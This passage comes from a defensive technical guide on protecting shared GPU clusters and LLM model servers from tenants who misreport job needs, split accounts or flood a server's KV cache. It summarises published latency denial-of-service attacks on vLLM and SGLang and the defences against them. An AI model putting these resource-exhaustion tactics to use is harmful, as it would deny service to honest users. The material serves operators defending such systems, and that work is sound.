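| First-come-first-served | No gain without backfill | No gain | No gain | Get round per-account caps |
| Shortest-job-first | Large gain from understating | Gain if the rule ranks jobs by GPU-hours | No gain | Little gain, since splitting jobs works as well |
| Fair-share | No gain if it charges for actual time | Overstating costs future priority | Gain if urgent classes are free | A fresh share for each account |
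| DRF | Not considered | No gain, under the conditions above | Not considered | A larger total share |

### One person with several accounts

The DRF proof assumes that each tenant is one person or team. Suppose B opens a second account on a cluster with 90 CPUs and 180 GB, and submits the same kind of task from both accounts. The scheduler now equalises three dominant shares, and the CPUs run out when each share reaches 40%. A drops from 30 tasks to 18, while B rises from 20 to 24, with 12 on each account, without misreporting any task. With ten accounts, B could push A's dominant share from 67% down to about 10%.

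Fair-share has the same weakness, since a new account starts with no recorded use. The remedy for both is to divide the cluster first among the organisations or projects that pay for it, and then among the users inside each. Slurm's default method, Fair Tree, does this by ranking accounts against each other before it ranks the people in them, so a project does not move ahead of another by enrolling twenty new students. Someone who can create a new project still gains a share, which is another reason to let few people create accounts.

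Some schedulers deliberately split one tenant into several users. Mo, Xu and Lau (2024), in *Optimal Resource Efficiency with Fairness in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, treat each type of job that a tenant runs as a separate "virtual user". They note that this alone could unfairly raise the tenant's total, so they divide the tenant's weight among its virtual users. When one of their test tenants added a second type of job after 40 minutes, the two types ran at about equal speed, each at half the speed of the other tenants' jobs. This works because the scheduler has a record that both virtual users belong to one tenant, which it lacks when one person registers two accounts under different names.

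### Tenants who do not mind losing

Strategy-proof queue rules address selfish behavior. Users can't get more computing by lying, which deters a researcher in a hurry but not someone who will accept less computing to make other people's work fail.

On the cluster with 90 CPUs and 180 GB, suppose B claims 8 GB per task when it needs 1 GB. Memory becomes B's dominant resource and runs out before the CPUs do. B drops from 20 tasks to 11, as the theory predicts, but A also drops from 30 to 23, losing nearly a quarter of its work even though DRF worked as designed. Most of the memory B holds is idle.

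DRF has another property, called sharing incentive, that is more useful against a hostile tenant. Each of n tenants is sure of at least 1 ÷ n of its dominant resource, whatever the others claim, so none does worse than it would with a private 1 ÷ n slice of the cluster. This holds because tenants who have all reached a dominant share of s each hold at most s of any resource, so together they cannot exhaust anything until s reaches 1 ÷ n. With two tenants, A can always run 22 tasks, and B's lie about memory pushed A almost down to that minimum.

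The floor depends on the number of accounts, so B's ten accounts would lower it from a half to an eleventh. It also applies only after everyone's tasks have had a chance to start. If the hostile tenant filled an idle cluster with week-long jobs, A would get its share only when those jobs ended or the scheduler preempted them. An operator who relies on fair division to limit sabotage therefore needs a cap on run time, or preemption that returns each tenant to its share. An essential service is safer with its own guaranteed capacity that doesn't depend on the number of tenants.

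### Rules for GPUs

A training job can run at very different speeds depending on which GPUs it gets and how close together they are, and DRF does not account for this. Themis, which Kshiteej Mahajan and colleagues published in 2020, compares finish times in clusters of identical GPUs. It estimates how long each job will take in the shared cluster and divides that by how long the job would take with an equal share of the cluster to itself. A job that would take 10 hours in its own quarter of a four-tenant cluster, but takes 12 in the shared one, has a ratio of 1.2. When GPUs come free, Themis offers them to the tenants with the highest ratios, whose software bids by reporting how much each possible set of GPUs would improve the ratio.

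Themis borrows an auction design that withholds part of what each winner would have received. It withholds more from winners whose presence does more harm to the other bidders, so a tenant that exaggerates loses GPUs. The proof that bidders should tell the truth assumes that a bundle twice as big is worth twice as much, but doubling the GPUs usually less than doubles training speed. The proof also covers one auction at a time, and Mo and colleagues describe Themis's sharing incentive as best-effort. Expiring GPU leases are a more reliable protection against a malicious bidder.

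Clusters that mix GPU generations have another problem, because some jobs benefit from newer chips much more than others. Mo and colleagues found that VGG, an image model, trained 1.39 times as fast on an RTX 3090 as on the slowest card in their comparison, while an LSTM, an older kind of language model, trained 2.15 times as fast. Assigning the fast cards to the jobs with the largest speedup gets more training done, but it also gives every tenant a reason to exaggerate that speedup.

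One of their examples has two tenants sharing one slow GPU and one fast GPU. Tenant 1's jobs run twice as fast on the fast GPU, and tenant 2's run five times as fast. One natural rule maximises total speed, provided neither tenant would prefer the other's allocation. If both tenants are honest, tenant 1 gets the slow GPU and a quarter of the fast one. The table shows each job's speed as a multiple of its speed on the slow GPU.

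| Reports under the envy-free rule | Tenant 1's speed | Tenant 2's speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 1.50 | 3.75 | 5.25 |
| Tenant 1 claims a speedup of 4 | 1.75 | 3.13 | 4.88 |
| Both exaggerate until the rule splits each card equally | 1.50 | 3.00 | 4.50 |

Tenant 1 gains about 17% from its lie, which gives tenant 2 a reason to lie as well. If both lie, tenant 1's gain disappears and tenant 2 is worse off than when both were honest. Mo and colleagues prove more generally that a rule that gets the most training speed its fairness conditions allow cannot combine strategy-proofness with either envy-freeness or sharing incentive. They also give examples in which a tenant gains between 3% and 6% by inflating its speedup under two earlier schedulers for mixed clusters, Gandiva_fair and Gavel.

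The paper's own scheduler, OEF, lets the administrator choose between two modes. The cooperative mode uses the envy-free rule above and is meant for organisations that trust their tenants. The non-cooperative mode maximises total speed while keeping every tenant at the same multiple of its slow-card speed. In the example, that multiple is 2.14 for both tenants. If tenant 1 claims a speedup of 4, the scheduler gives it less of the fast card to keep the reported speeds equal, and its real multiple falls to 1.89. A test on 24 GPUs of three types gave a similar result. A tenant that inflated its speedup got less throughput than before, the honest tenants got more, and the cluster's total throughput fell by about 10%.

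In this mode, rewarding honest requests leaves Tenant 2 worse off than with a private slice. It runs at 2.14, but could run at 3.00 with half of each card to itself. The paper's summary table lists every fairness property for OEF, but those properties belong to different modes, and the paper's theorems show that they can't all hold together at full efficiency.

The proof is also narrower than the term "strategy-proof" suggests, because it covers only tenants that report speedups at or above the true ones. A tenant can gain by understating its speedup. If tenant 1 claims that the fast card gives it no speedup, the equal-speed rule compensates by raising its share of that card from 57% to 67%. Its real speed rises from 2.14 to 2.33, and tenant 2's falls to 1.67. OEF measures speedups with a short test run, which makes false figures harder to supply, but the tenant chooses which job to test.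 An operator who adopts this kind of rule should also measure speeds on the real jobs and compare them with the test run.

### Run-time estimates and backfill

Backfill uses the time limits that users declare to estimate when running jobs will end. A user who understates a job's limit can get it into a gap that is too short for it, although the scheduler may stop the job before it finishes. Many users overstate the limit to be safe, which seems harmless by comparison.

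In the four-machine example, overstating a job's length can delay another team's work by four hours. Vision training originally took two machines at noon for four hours, and language training, which needs all four machines, had a reservation from 16:00. If the vision team declares eight hours for the same job, the scheduler moves that reservation to 20:00. Robotics training, which needs one machine for eight hours, then fits ahead of language training and starts at noon.

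Vision training really ends at 16:00, but robotics training holds its machine until 20:00, so language training waits four hours longer than it should. The vision team's second job, the three-hour test, fills the new gap and starts at 16:00, six hours earlier than before. The team's fair-share usage for the training job stays the same because Slurm counts the four hours the job used.

Tenants may overstate run times out of caution, habit or malice, and the records would look the same in each case. Comparing each tenant's declared and actual times every month at least shows who overstates consistently. A site can also shorten the maximum time limit, or charge for a small part of the declared time that a job did not use. Failed jobs should be exempt from this charge, since it would annoy people whose jobs crash early.

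In 2007, Dan Tsafrir, Yoav Etsion and Dror Feitelson proposed separating the two uses of the estimate. The scheduler still stops a job when it reaches the user's estimate, but it plans backfill with its own prediction, which can be as simple as the average length of that user's last two jobs. If a job outlasts its prediction, the scheduler corrects the prediction and lets the job continue. This removes much of the benefit of a false estimate, but it gives users a reason to manipulate their job history, because anyone whose recent jobs were all short will get a short prediction for a long one.

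### Schedulers that predict or learn

Some research schedulers go further and base the queue order itself on predictions. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Prediction-Assisted Online Distributed Deep Learning Workload Scheduling in GPU Clusters* that people exploring settings for a model commonly submit many training runs and end most of them early, so the stated number of training steps can be far from the real one even when nobody is lying. Since most training jobs recur, the researchers trained a statistical model on past runs to predict the number of steps, and used the predictions to let shorter jobs go first. In their experiments, this cut total completion time by 92% in the most favourable comparison with another scheduler.

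Their scheduler does not interrupt a job once it has started, which avoids having to save and reload large models. But a long job wrongly predicted to be short keeps its GPUs until it finishes. A tenant with a history of short runs could exploit this by submitting a long job with the same description. Operators can limit the damage by using predictions only to order the queue and setting a hard limit on how long each job may run. If a tenant's jobs repeatedly run several times longer than predicted, the scheduler can temporarily stop using predictions for that tenant.

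Other schedulers learn their whole policy by reinforcement learning, which rewards a neural network when jobs in a simulated cluster finish sooner. In *RLScheduler*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2019) applied this to batch jobs on supercomputers. Decima, another research scheduler from 2019, handles data-processing jobs made up of many linked steps. Learned schedulers can adapt their policies to different types of job, according to Duan and Wu (2021) in *Improving Learning-Based DAG Scheduling by Inserting Deliberate Idle Slots*. But nobody wrote the policy down, so an administrator cannot easily tell what behaviour it rewards.

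In *Multi-level Explanation of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Scheduling*, Zhang, Wang and Zomaya (2022) worked out some of what Decima favors. They trained it on a standard set of database queries, recorded its choices and fitted simpler models to them. When a worker process came free and was already set up for one of the waiting jobs, Decima gave it to that job about 89% of the time. Otherwise, it tended to pick small pieces of work.

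The researchers then tested whether a user could exploit this pattern. They split a step of 13 parallel tasks into one step with a single task and another with 12. The job did the same work alongside the same background jobs, but it finished 8.7% sooner. Nine of the ten jobs they altered this way finished faster, and the average gain was 11.3%. Decima started the small piece early, and the worker process then tended to stay with the same job.

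The altered jobs declared their needs accurately, so checking declared against actual needs would have found nothing wrong. The evidence is also thin because the experiment used only ten benchmark jobs, which were database queries rather than GPU training. The researchers suspected that the trick slowed other users' jobs but did not measure the slowdown, so the experiment gives no estimate of the harm a saboteur could do.

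Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Deep Learning and Job Scheduling in Clusters* (2021), describes a more systematic attack. It uses the gradients of the scheduler's neural network, which measure how the output responds to each input, to find changes to a job that win it more resources and an earlier start. An attacker would need the network itself or a good imitation of it. Zhang then trained the scheduler on such altered jobs, which reduced how often the attack worked and how much it gained.

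Training of this kind may not protect against alterations the scheduler wasn't trained on. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a broader survey of attacks on reinforcement learning, lists generalisation among the main unsolved problems. *Safety-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning in Job Scheduling* (Wang) describes a learned scheduler with "verified decision robustness". Before relying on such a guarantee, an operator should ask which changes to a job it covers, since a proof about small errors in declared run time may not cover a job that someone has split in two.

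Slurm and Kubernetes schedule jobs by explicit rules unless someone replaces the scheduler, so most operators are not exposed to attacks on learned schedulers today. A site that tries a learned scheduler should keep quotas and time limits outside it, and set a maximum wait after which jobs start in order of arrival.

### Search for workloads that a rule handles badly

People who test a queue rule by hand try only the attacks they can think of, but software can search for bad cases automatically. PISA, by Jared Coleman and Bhaskar Krishnamachari, compares two scheduling algorithms by looking for a workload on which one does much worse than the other. It starts with an arbitrary workload, makes one small change at a time, and keeps each change that widens the gap. Sometimes it also keeps a change that narrows the gap, to avoid getting stuck. In a comparison of 15 algorithms, some that performed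 similarly on ordinary benchmarks performed very differently on the workloads PISA found.

MetaOpt, which Microsoft researchers and colleagues published in 2024, uses a mathematical solver to find the input on which a rule falls furthest short of the best possible solution. The researchers found that a rule in production use for routing network traffic could need 30% more capacity than the best solution. MetaOpt has also found bad cases for rules that pack items with several dimensions into bins, which resembles placing jobs on machines.

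To use the same idea on a cluster, an operator needs a simulator of the scheduler and a score, such as the longest extra wait that any honest tenant suffers. The search should change only what a real tenant controls (the number, size, declared length and submission time of its jobs) and stay within that tenant's quota. Otherwise it will report attacks that the quota already prevents. The operator should then look for a pattern across the worst cases. If nearly all of them use long one-machine jobs, the operator should shorten the time limit, because blocking one workload would leave similar ones available. A search that finds nothing bad is weak evidence of safety, since it may not have run long enough. An attacker could use the results as instructions, so the operator should store them as carefully as passwords.

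### Replay a real trace with one hostile tenant

The most informative test runs a trace, or record of the cluster's past jobs, through a simulator with the site's real settings. The trace needs each job's submission time, owner, requested machines and GPUs, declared time limit and actual run time. The operator replays the trace first unchanged and then with one extra tenant that does as much harm as it can within its quota. The simulator should plan with the declared limits and end each job at its actual run time, because planning with the actual times would make backfill look better than it is.

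A common measure of harm is slowdown, which is (wait + run time) ÷ run time. A job that starts at once has a slowdown of 1. Very short jobs distort the measure, since a one-second job that waits an hour has a slowdown of 3,601, so analysts usually divide by ten seconds for any job shorter than that.

The four-machine example can substitute for a trace. In it, waits count from noon. The added tenant has a quota of one machine, no recent use, and one 24-hour job, which it submits just before noon.

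| Job | Start without hostile tenant | Start with hostile tenant | Slowdown without | Slowdown with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision training | 12:00 | 12:00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Language training | 16:00 | 12:00 next day | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Vision test | 22:00 | 16:00 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Robotics training | 22:00 | 12:00 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Speech test | 12:00 | 16:00 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The damage is clear only when the operator compares each job's results between the two runs. Language training waits six times as long, and its slowdown triples, as does the speech test's. The average wait rises from 4.8 hours to 6.4, which a busy day might also cause, and the highest slowdown on the cluster changes little, from 4.3 to 5.0. Two of the honest jobs start earlier than before. The operator should therefore record the largest increase for any honest tenant between the two runs, along with the tenant's name.

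The operator can then change a rule and replay the trace. With an eight-hour cap on run time, the hostile job ends at 20:00 and language training can start then, with a slowdown of 2.3. But if the hostile tenant has another eight-hour job waiting, its unused fair-share still puts it ahead, and it can take the machine again. A replay of a single day could miss much of this, so the test should cover several weeks of trace, including the busiest. To help jobs that need the whole cluster, the operator could try a fixed window, perhaps twice a week, when they can start because all smaller jobs must finish before it opens.

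After simulating one hostile job, the operator should repeat the run with a burst of small jobs, small jobs that each tie up part of a different machine, overstated time limits, and a quota divided between two accounts, and then add the worst workloads found by an automatic search. Whatever workload the operator adds, the honest jobs in a replay arrive at the same times however long the queue gets. Real users would give up, resubmit or move their work to another cluster, so the simulated waits are better for comparing rules than for forecasting an actual attack.

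The operator should base the pass mark on how much delay the services that depend on the cluster can tolerate. The fraud detector's nightly update had five hours of slack, so a set of rules fails if any hostile tenant can make that update wait longer than five hours while staying within its quota. The operator should rerun the test whenever a weight, quota or time limit changes, or a large new tenant joins.

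## Protect the queue inside a model server

Replaying a trace tests only the cluster's queue. The queue inside a model server needs its own controls, because the cluster's quotas and priorities have no effect there.

### How vLLM admits, blocks and preempts requests

vLLM is a widely used open-source model server. When it starts, it claims a set share of the GPU's memory. The model's parameters take up part of this, and vLLM divides most of the rest into blocks for the KV cache, each with room for a small, fixed number of tokens. The scheduler keeps one list of waiting requests and one of running requests, and it checks them before every generation step.

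According to vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning*, the scheduler gives each running request its next token before it starts on any new prompt. It uses the rest of the step's token budget for prefill, the stage in which the server processes a prompt, and splits a long prompt into chunks if necessary. This keeps one long document from stalling other users' answers, but it saves no memory, because the document still occupies the same number of blocks in the end.

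Before admitting a waiting request, the scheduler checks whether enough blocks are free for its prompt. By default it takes requests in order of arrival and stops at the first one that does not fit, which causes head-of-line blocking.

A request keeps its blocks until it finishes, and vLLM doesn't reserve blocks in advance for its answer. Suppose a simplified server has 1,000 blocks of 16 tokens each, and 50 identical requests arrive together, each with a 320-token prompt that fills 20 blocks. The scheduler can admit all 50 at once. If each answer runs to 480 tokens, every request will need 50 blocks by the end, and the server has room for only 20 requests of that size.

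When a running request needs another block and none is free, the scheduler preempts the most recently admitted request, releases its blocks, and puts it at the front of the waiting list. In the example, about 30 of the 50 requests are preempted before the first answers are complete. Current versions of vLLM recompute by default, so the server discards the preempted request's KV data and later reprocesses the prompt and the partial answer. A request preempted after 400 tokens of its answer has 720 tokens to process again, and its user sees the answer stall partway through.

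In the worst case, the work of recomputing a request grows with the square of its length. Copying its KV data to the machine's ordinary memory and back instead takes time proportional to the length. vLLM (2026) describes a newer feature that keeps copied KV data in ordinary memory for reuse. A preempted request whose data is still there should be able to reload it, which would reduce the work each preemption causes. This does not enlarge the GPU's memory, so new requests can still get stuck.

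### What attacks on a shared server achieved

For several years, researchers have looked for prompts that make a model write for as long as possible. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) groups these with other latency attacks, which make a model do an unusual amount of computation. An attack can need only one well-formed prompt of ordinary size, so limits on the number and size of requests often don't stop it.

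In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how such prompts affect other people's requests. They ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on vLLM with a batch size of 16, and made between half and three quarters of the requests hostile. The hostile prompts came from LoopLLM, a published attack that traps a model in repetition. Other users' time to first token rose by only 3% to 5.7%, and the time between tokens, which determines how fast an answer appears, rose by about 7%.

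Continuous batching explains the small effect, because a long answer occupies only one of the 16 places in the batch. Wang and colleagues derive a limit on the average delay that one hostile request adds to another user's wait:

added wait ≤ time to process the hostile prompt ÷ batch size

If the prompt takes 100 milliseconds to process, the added wait is at most about 6 milliseconds, however long the answer gets. This holds only if the server has spare memory and is less than about 94% busy.

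The researchers then put pressure on memory by keeping the shared KV cache nearly full, so that the scheduler blocked new requests and repeatedly preempted running ones. The table gives the mean time to first token for ordinary users, in seconds. ExtendAttack, another published attack, forces a model into long reasoning. The last column shows the results of memory pressure from plainly worded prompts.

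| Model | No attack | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Memory pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 11.05 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 97.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 8B) | 0.08 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 5.31 |

A wait of 98 seconds makes a chat service useless. Long waits were spread differently across requests on the two models. On Qwen3-8B, the slowest 1% of requests waited about 400 seconds or more, and those requests alone account for at least 4 of the 11 seconds in the mean. On Gemma3-12B, the slowest 1% waited 168 seconds or more, which is not far above the mean, so long waits must have been common. Answers also appeared more slowly once they had started. On Qwen3-8B, the time per token rose from 35 to 194 milliseconds.

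The attack on Qwen3-8B took 180 requests, which would have cost $0.75 at the prices the researchers assumed. Neither a limit on requests per minute nor a spending cap is likely to stop an attack that small.

The table also weakens the paper's claim that ordinary latency attacks are largely ineffective. In these longer comparisons, LoopLLM and ExtendAttack did serious harm because they also used up memory, and on the distilled DeepSeek model ExtendAttack did more damage than the plainly worded version of the new attack. The paper puts the new attack's delay at 20 to 280 times that of existing attacks, but on Qwen3-8B it was only about six times LoopLLM's. An operator whose server is short of memory should therefore treat any long-answer attack as dangerous.

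### How far the results apply

Wang and colleagues used vLLM 0.11.2 with its default settings on one server with eight NVIDIA L40S GPUs. The figures in the table come from a model running on a single GPU. The server admitted requests in arrival order, without per-tenant memory quotas or prompt filtering. Many commercial services probably have at least some of these protections. The researchers did not attack any public service or test models split across several machines. Newer versions of vLLM may handle admission differently.

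The attack caused less delay when they spread the model over more GPUs, which gave it a larger KV cache. Going from two GPUs to four cut the delay considerably, and with eight the attack no longer worked. But they kept the attack the same size, so a bigger one might have filled the bigger cache. On a real service, honest traffic also tends to grow until it uses the extra memory.

The type of traffic mattered too. Qwen3-8B's mean time to first token reached 11.05 seconds when ordinary users sent short instructions, but 2.57 seconds when they held long conversations. Slow answers affected long conversations more, but a service that handles mostly short questions is not necessarily safe.

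The researchers repeated the attack on SGLang, another open-source model server, where simpler attacks were sometimes just as harmful. On Gemma3-12B, LoopLLM raised the mean time to first token to 267 seconds, compared with 212 for the new attack. SGLang reserves memory for each answer in advance, up to 4,096 tokens per request. With the 16,000-token cache from the earlier example, three requests with 320-token prompts and that maximum reservation would hold over 13,000 tokens, leaving too little room for a fourth even if all three answers turned out to be one line long. vLLM would admit far more requests but risk preempting them later, so an operator choosing between the two has to decide whether delayed admission or preemption is easier to tolerate.

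No independent replication appears to have been published by November 2026. Gu and colleagues discuss the study in their survey but did not rerun it. The basic mechanism is still credible, because the blocking rule is in the servers' public code and vLLM's documentation warns that preemption slows responses. The exact delays are less certain and should not go into a capacity plan.

There is less evidence for the defences. Wang and colleagues tested only a few and mostly argue for them from how the scheduler works. This is common in the field. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of the security of hosted models and found that researchers had tested defences on production services less than half as often as attacks. Only 13.3% of the work covered availability and cost, providers' honesty about what they serve, or accountability.

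### Cap the length of answers

An output cap ends an answer after a set number of tokens, which frees the request's memory. Without a cap, a single request can hold its memory blocks and keep adding more until the model stops by itself or reaches its context limit, the longest text it can handle.

The best evidence for caps is indirect. Wang and colleagues ran the same attack on Llama-3.1-8B with prompt and answer together limited to 8,192 tokens. The mean time to first token was 0.13 seconds under attack and 0.14 without it, so the attack had no visible effect on waiting. But this model also tends to end its answers early, so the test does not isolate the effect of the limit. Answers still slowed down, from 32 to about 54 milliseconds per token. Wang and colleagues call this minimal, but at that rate a 500-token answer takes 27 seconds instead of 16.

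The cap has to cover all the work a request creates. Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on the work that enters a compute-heavy stage from limits on the results that leave it. Suppose a reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens of hidden working before a 200-token answer. A 500-token cap on the visible answer would not reduce the memory the request uses. An operator should check that the server counts hidden tokens towards the limit.

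A cap also limits only the size of each request. If the 1,000-block server from the earlier example allows 320 tokens of prompt and 480 of answer, no request can exceed 50 blocks, but 19 such requests can still hold 950 blocks. The operator needs a limit on simultaneous requests too.

When an output cap cuts off a long report or a large piece of code, the user has to ask the model to continue, and the server may have to process the earlier text again. Wang and colleagues argue that strict caps conflict with the industry's move towards much longer contexts. Setting different caps for different uses reduces the problem, since a customer support assistant rarely needs more than a few hundred tokens and a coding tool may need thousands. The operator should set the caps at the gateway in front of the model server, so that the sender cannot raise them.

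### Give each verified customer a memory quota

A memory quota limits the total number of KV cache blocks that one customer's requests can hold. Unlike a limit on requests per minute, it restricts the resource that the attack uses up.

Suppose the same pool of 1,000 blocks saturates at 950, because the next request in line usually needs more than the remaining 50. Honest users hold 500 blocks. Without a quota, one hostile customer needs only 450 more to block the queue. With a cap of 100 blocks, that customer can bring the total only to 600. But someone with five identities can ask for 500 blocks, which would take the total to 1,000 and saturate the pool. The cap therefore has to apply to each verified customer. If it applies to each key, one customer with five keys gets five quotas, and so does a thief who has stolen keys from five accounts.

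The number of identities an attacker needs is the free memory below saturation divided by the cap, rounded up:

identities needed = (saturation point − blocks held by honest users) ÷ cap per identity

At a quiet hour this gives 450 ÷ 100, which rounds up to five. If honest users hold 800 blocks at the busiest time of day, the result is 150 ÷ 100, so two are enough. Cutting the cap to 40 blocks would raise the number at that hour to four. An operator who sizes quotas from average use will overestimate the protection those quotas give at peak times.

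To rule out saturation whatever customers do, the quotas would have to add up to less than 950 blocks. With 20 customers, each could have at most 47 blocks, or about 750 tokens, little more than a page of text. A customer with a longer document could not submit it even if the server were idle. Real caches are much larger, but the same conflict arises when there are many customers and some send long documents. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that restricting each client's memory makes sharing fairer but can leave capacity unused.

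One compromise is to let customers borrow idle blocks above their quota and to preempt their requests first when someone else needs the space. Recomputation then delays the borrower's requests. Kueue's cohorts lend out GPU quota similarly, but on a much longer timescale.

Verification is harder for services with free accounts, because an attacker can open many of them. Such a service could put all unverified accounts under one shared quota, so that five new accounts could hold no more memory than one. Honest free users would have to share that memory with the attacker, but paying customers would keep theirs. Verified customers can still collude, so the operator should leave enough free memory to withstand several of them acting together.

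Operators may have to build this themselves. Peng (2025) notes in *Fair LLM Serving Through Balanced GPU KV Cache Allocation* that vLLM's default scheduler does not balance cache use between tenants. Peng's alternative counts the cache blocks each tenant uses over time and favours tenants that have used fewer. It improved fairness by up to 4% and cut completion times by up to 18.71%. These gains are modest, and favouring light users is a weaker protection than enforcing a hard limit.

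*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) specifies a stricter design for organisations that run their own servers. The design sets one limit for the whole cache, one for each department and one for each user session, and labels every piece of cached data with the session that produced it. The department limits follow the organisation's existing access roles. This suits a hospital or a ministry, where an administrator already knows each person's department, but the paper gives no evidence of how the design performs under attack. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of KV cache management, lists per-session memory budgets and isolation between tenants' sessions among the open questions.

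A gateway can approximate a quota without changes to the model server. It adds up the memory each customer's running requests could use, counting the full prompt and the longest answer the cap allows, and holds back any request that would take the total over the limit. In the earlier example, each question could grow to 800 tokens, or 50 blocks, so a customer with a 100-block quota could run two at once. Most answers end before the cap, so this method reserves more memory than customers use and holds back some requests that would have fitted.

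### Let small requests pass a blocked one

If the request at the front of the queue does not fit in memory, the scheduler can skip it and admit smaller ones from further back. This removes most of the blocking that caused the long waits in Wang and colleagues' tests, and it uses memory that would otherwise stay empty.

Letting small requests skip ahead can delay large ones. Suppose a request needs 300 blocks and 200 are free. If the scheduler keeps filling the free space with 20-block requests, there may never be 300 free blocks. The operator can limit the wait by stopping all skipping once a request has been at the front of the queue for, say, 20 seconds. The server then gathers free blocks until the large request fits. Everyone behind it waits in the meantime, so a customer who keeps sending large requests can still cause delays, though shorter ones.

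Skipping also gives an attacker a reason to send many small requests, and it doesn't free the memory that running requests already hold. The running requests will continue to slow everyone's answers and may trigger more preemptions. Skipping works better with a quota.

The server could also preempt the request that holds the most memory, instead of the newest one as vLLM does by default. Wang and colleagues suggest this rule but did not test it. An attacker's large requests would then be among the first preempted, but so would an honest lawyer's 200-page contract, which the server would have to process again from the start. Preempting requests from the customer furthest over quota would be fairer, if the server tracks quotas.

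### Fair queueing with the Virtual Token Counter

Most commercial services limit each customer's requests per minute. Sheng and colleagues point out that such a limit refuses requests even when the server is idle and counts a 200-token request the same as a 2,000-token one. They proposed the Virtual Token Counter (VTC), which applies the fair-share idea to tokens. Adding it to an existing server takes about 100 lines of code.

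VTC keeps a running score for each customer. Input and output tokens add points at different rates because output takes more server time to produce. Whenever there is room for another request, the scheduler picks the oldest waiting request from the customer with the lowest score. It adds the points for the prompt at once and those for the answer as the server writes it, so it does not need an advance estimate of the answer's length.

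Suppose an input token counts as one point and an output token as two. One customer sends 50 requests, each with 500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and then a second customer sends a single short question. If the server handled requests in order of arrival, the question would wait behind all 50. Under VTC, the second customer starts with the same number of points as the first, whose total keeps rising as its requests run. The short question therefore goes next, as soon as the server has room for it.

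The starting level matters because a customer who has been away would otherwise return with a very low score and go ahead of everyone, as the idle tenant did in the four-machine example. VTC prevents this by raising the customer's score to at least the lowest score among those waiting.

The main guarantee covers two customers who both have requests waiting throughout some period. The points they receive in that period can differ by at most:

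2 × the larger of (input weight × longest prompt) and (output weight × tokens that fit in memory)

For the 16,000-token cache and an output weight of two, the limit is 64,000 points, whether the period lasts a minute or a day. A second guarantee concerns someone who sends an occasional request and has nothing else waiting or running. The request starts within a time that does not depend on how many requests the others send:

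longest wait = 2 × (customers − 1) × the larger of the same two amounts ÷ the server's slowest processing rate

If the server handles at least 4,000 points per second, the longest wait is 64 seconds with five customers and about five minutes with twenty. Typical waits should be far shorter. Fair queueing still does not remove the problem of multiple identities, since a person with 15 extra accounts raises both the longest wait and their own share of the server.

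VTC also leaves part of the memory problem unsolved. In the published algorithm, the scheduler stops admitting requests if the one it has chosen does not fit, so a large request from a customer with a low score can block the queue. VTC doesn't preempt running requests, so if an attacker's requests already fill the cache, it can choose who goes next but cannot make room for them. Wang and colleagues say that fair queueing removes most of the blocking caused by arrival order. That seems right for a flood of requests but too optimistic for a cache that is already full.

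Users with long documents can face long waits. A 12,000-token document uses 12,000 points before the answer begins, as many as 24 short questions with 100 tokens of input and 200 of output. Once the server has processed it, that customer waits while the others catch up. Plain VTC still gives the customer an equal share of points over time. But the document also needs 750 of the 1,000 blocks, and if the operator combines VTC with skipping, smaller requests may keep taking that space. Wang and colleagues warn that aggressive fairness can starve legitimate users with long contexts. A maximum wait, or a separate server for long documents, would protect them.

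Token counts also measure a customer's usage only roughly. *Equinox* (2025) argues that no single count can capture fairness, because what is fair to users can conflict with what is fair in the use of the hardware, and proposes a separate counter for each. Under the weights above, a request with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output counts as 10,000 points, and so does one with 400 of input and 4,800 of output. The second runs for nearly five times as many steps, and its total memory use over those steps is about 58% higher. VTC would count both the same, although the attack does its damage by holding memory for a long time. Sheng and colleagues' design accepts other formulas for measuring usage, so an operator could also count memory held over time.

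### Priority tiers and spare capacity

A service may want some customers to come first, such as an emergency call centre that shares a server with a marketing team. VTC can do this with weights. A customer with twice another's weight gains points half as fast for the same service, so it receives about twice the service when both have requests waiting. Strict priority is simpler and always admits the higher tier first, but the lower tier may get nothing during a busy period.

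Admitting high-priority requests first does not free memory that lower-tier requests already hold. If the emergency call centre must never wait for those requests to finish, the scheduler also has to preempt lower-tier requests before others and recompute them later. In vLLM, the sender can set the priority value in the request, so the gateway should overwrite it. The operator should also restrict who can use the top tier, as with the cluster's priority classes.

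Spare capacity helps against both attacks and peaks in honest demand. In the quota example, doubling the pool to 2,000 blocks and the saturation point to 1,900 leaves 1,400 blocks before saturation when honest users hold 500. With the cap still at 100 blocks per identity, an attacker would need 14 identities to saturate the pool, up from five. Without a quota, though, one customer could still saturate it by sending more requests.

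The vLLM documentation lists four ways to reduce preemption. The operator can give the server a larger share of each GPU's memory, run fewer requests at once, split each layer of the model across more GPUs, or spread the layers across more GPUs. Running fewer requests at once reduces pressure on memory, but new requests start to queue at a lower load. Splitting each layer adds communication between GPUs, and spreading the layers can add delay. Extra GPUs also cost money while idle.

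Most shared services can sensibly start with output caps and a limit on each customer's simultaneous requests, since existing software can usually apply both. They can then add memory quotas, followed by skipping or fair queueing, which need more changes to the scheduler and can hurt honest users with large requests.

The operator can test the limits on a copy of the server that no customers use. The test replays an hour of busy traffic, then replays it twice more while a test customer uses its full allowance, first through one key and then split between five. Honest users' waits should be about the same in the last two runs. If they are longer with five keys, the server is applying the quota to each key instead of to the customer. The operator should compare the slowest 1% of requests as well as the average, and check the number of preemptions, which vLLM reports. The operator should repeat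 the test after each upgrade, because a new version may change how the scheduler admits or preempts requests.

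## Decide which jobs may share a machine

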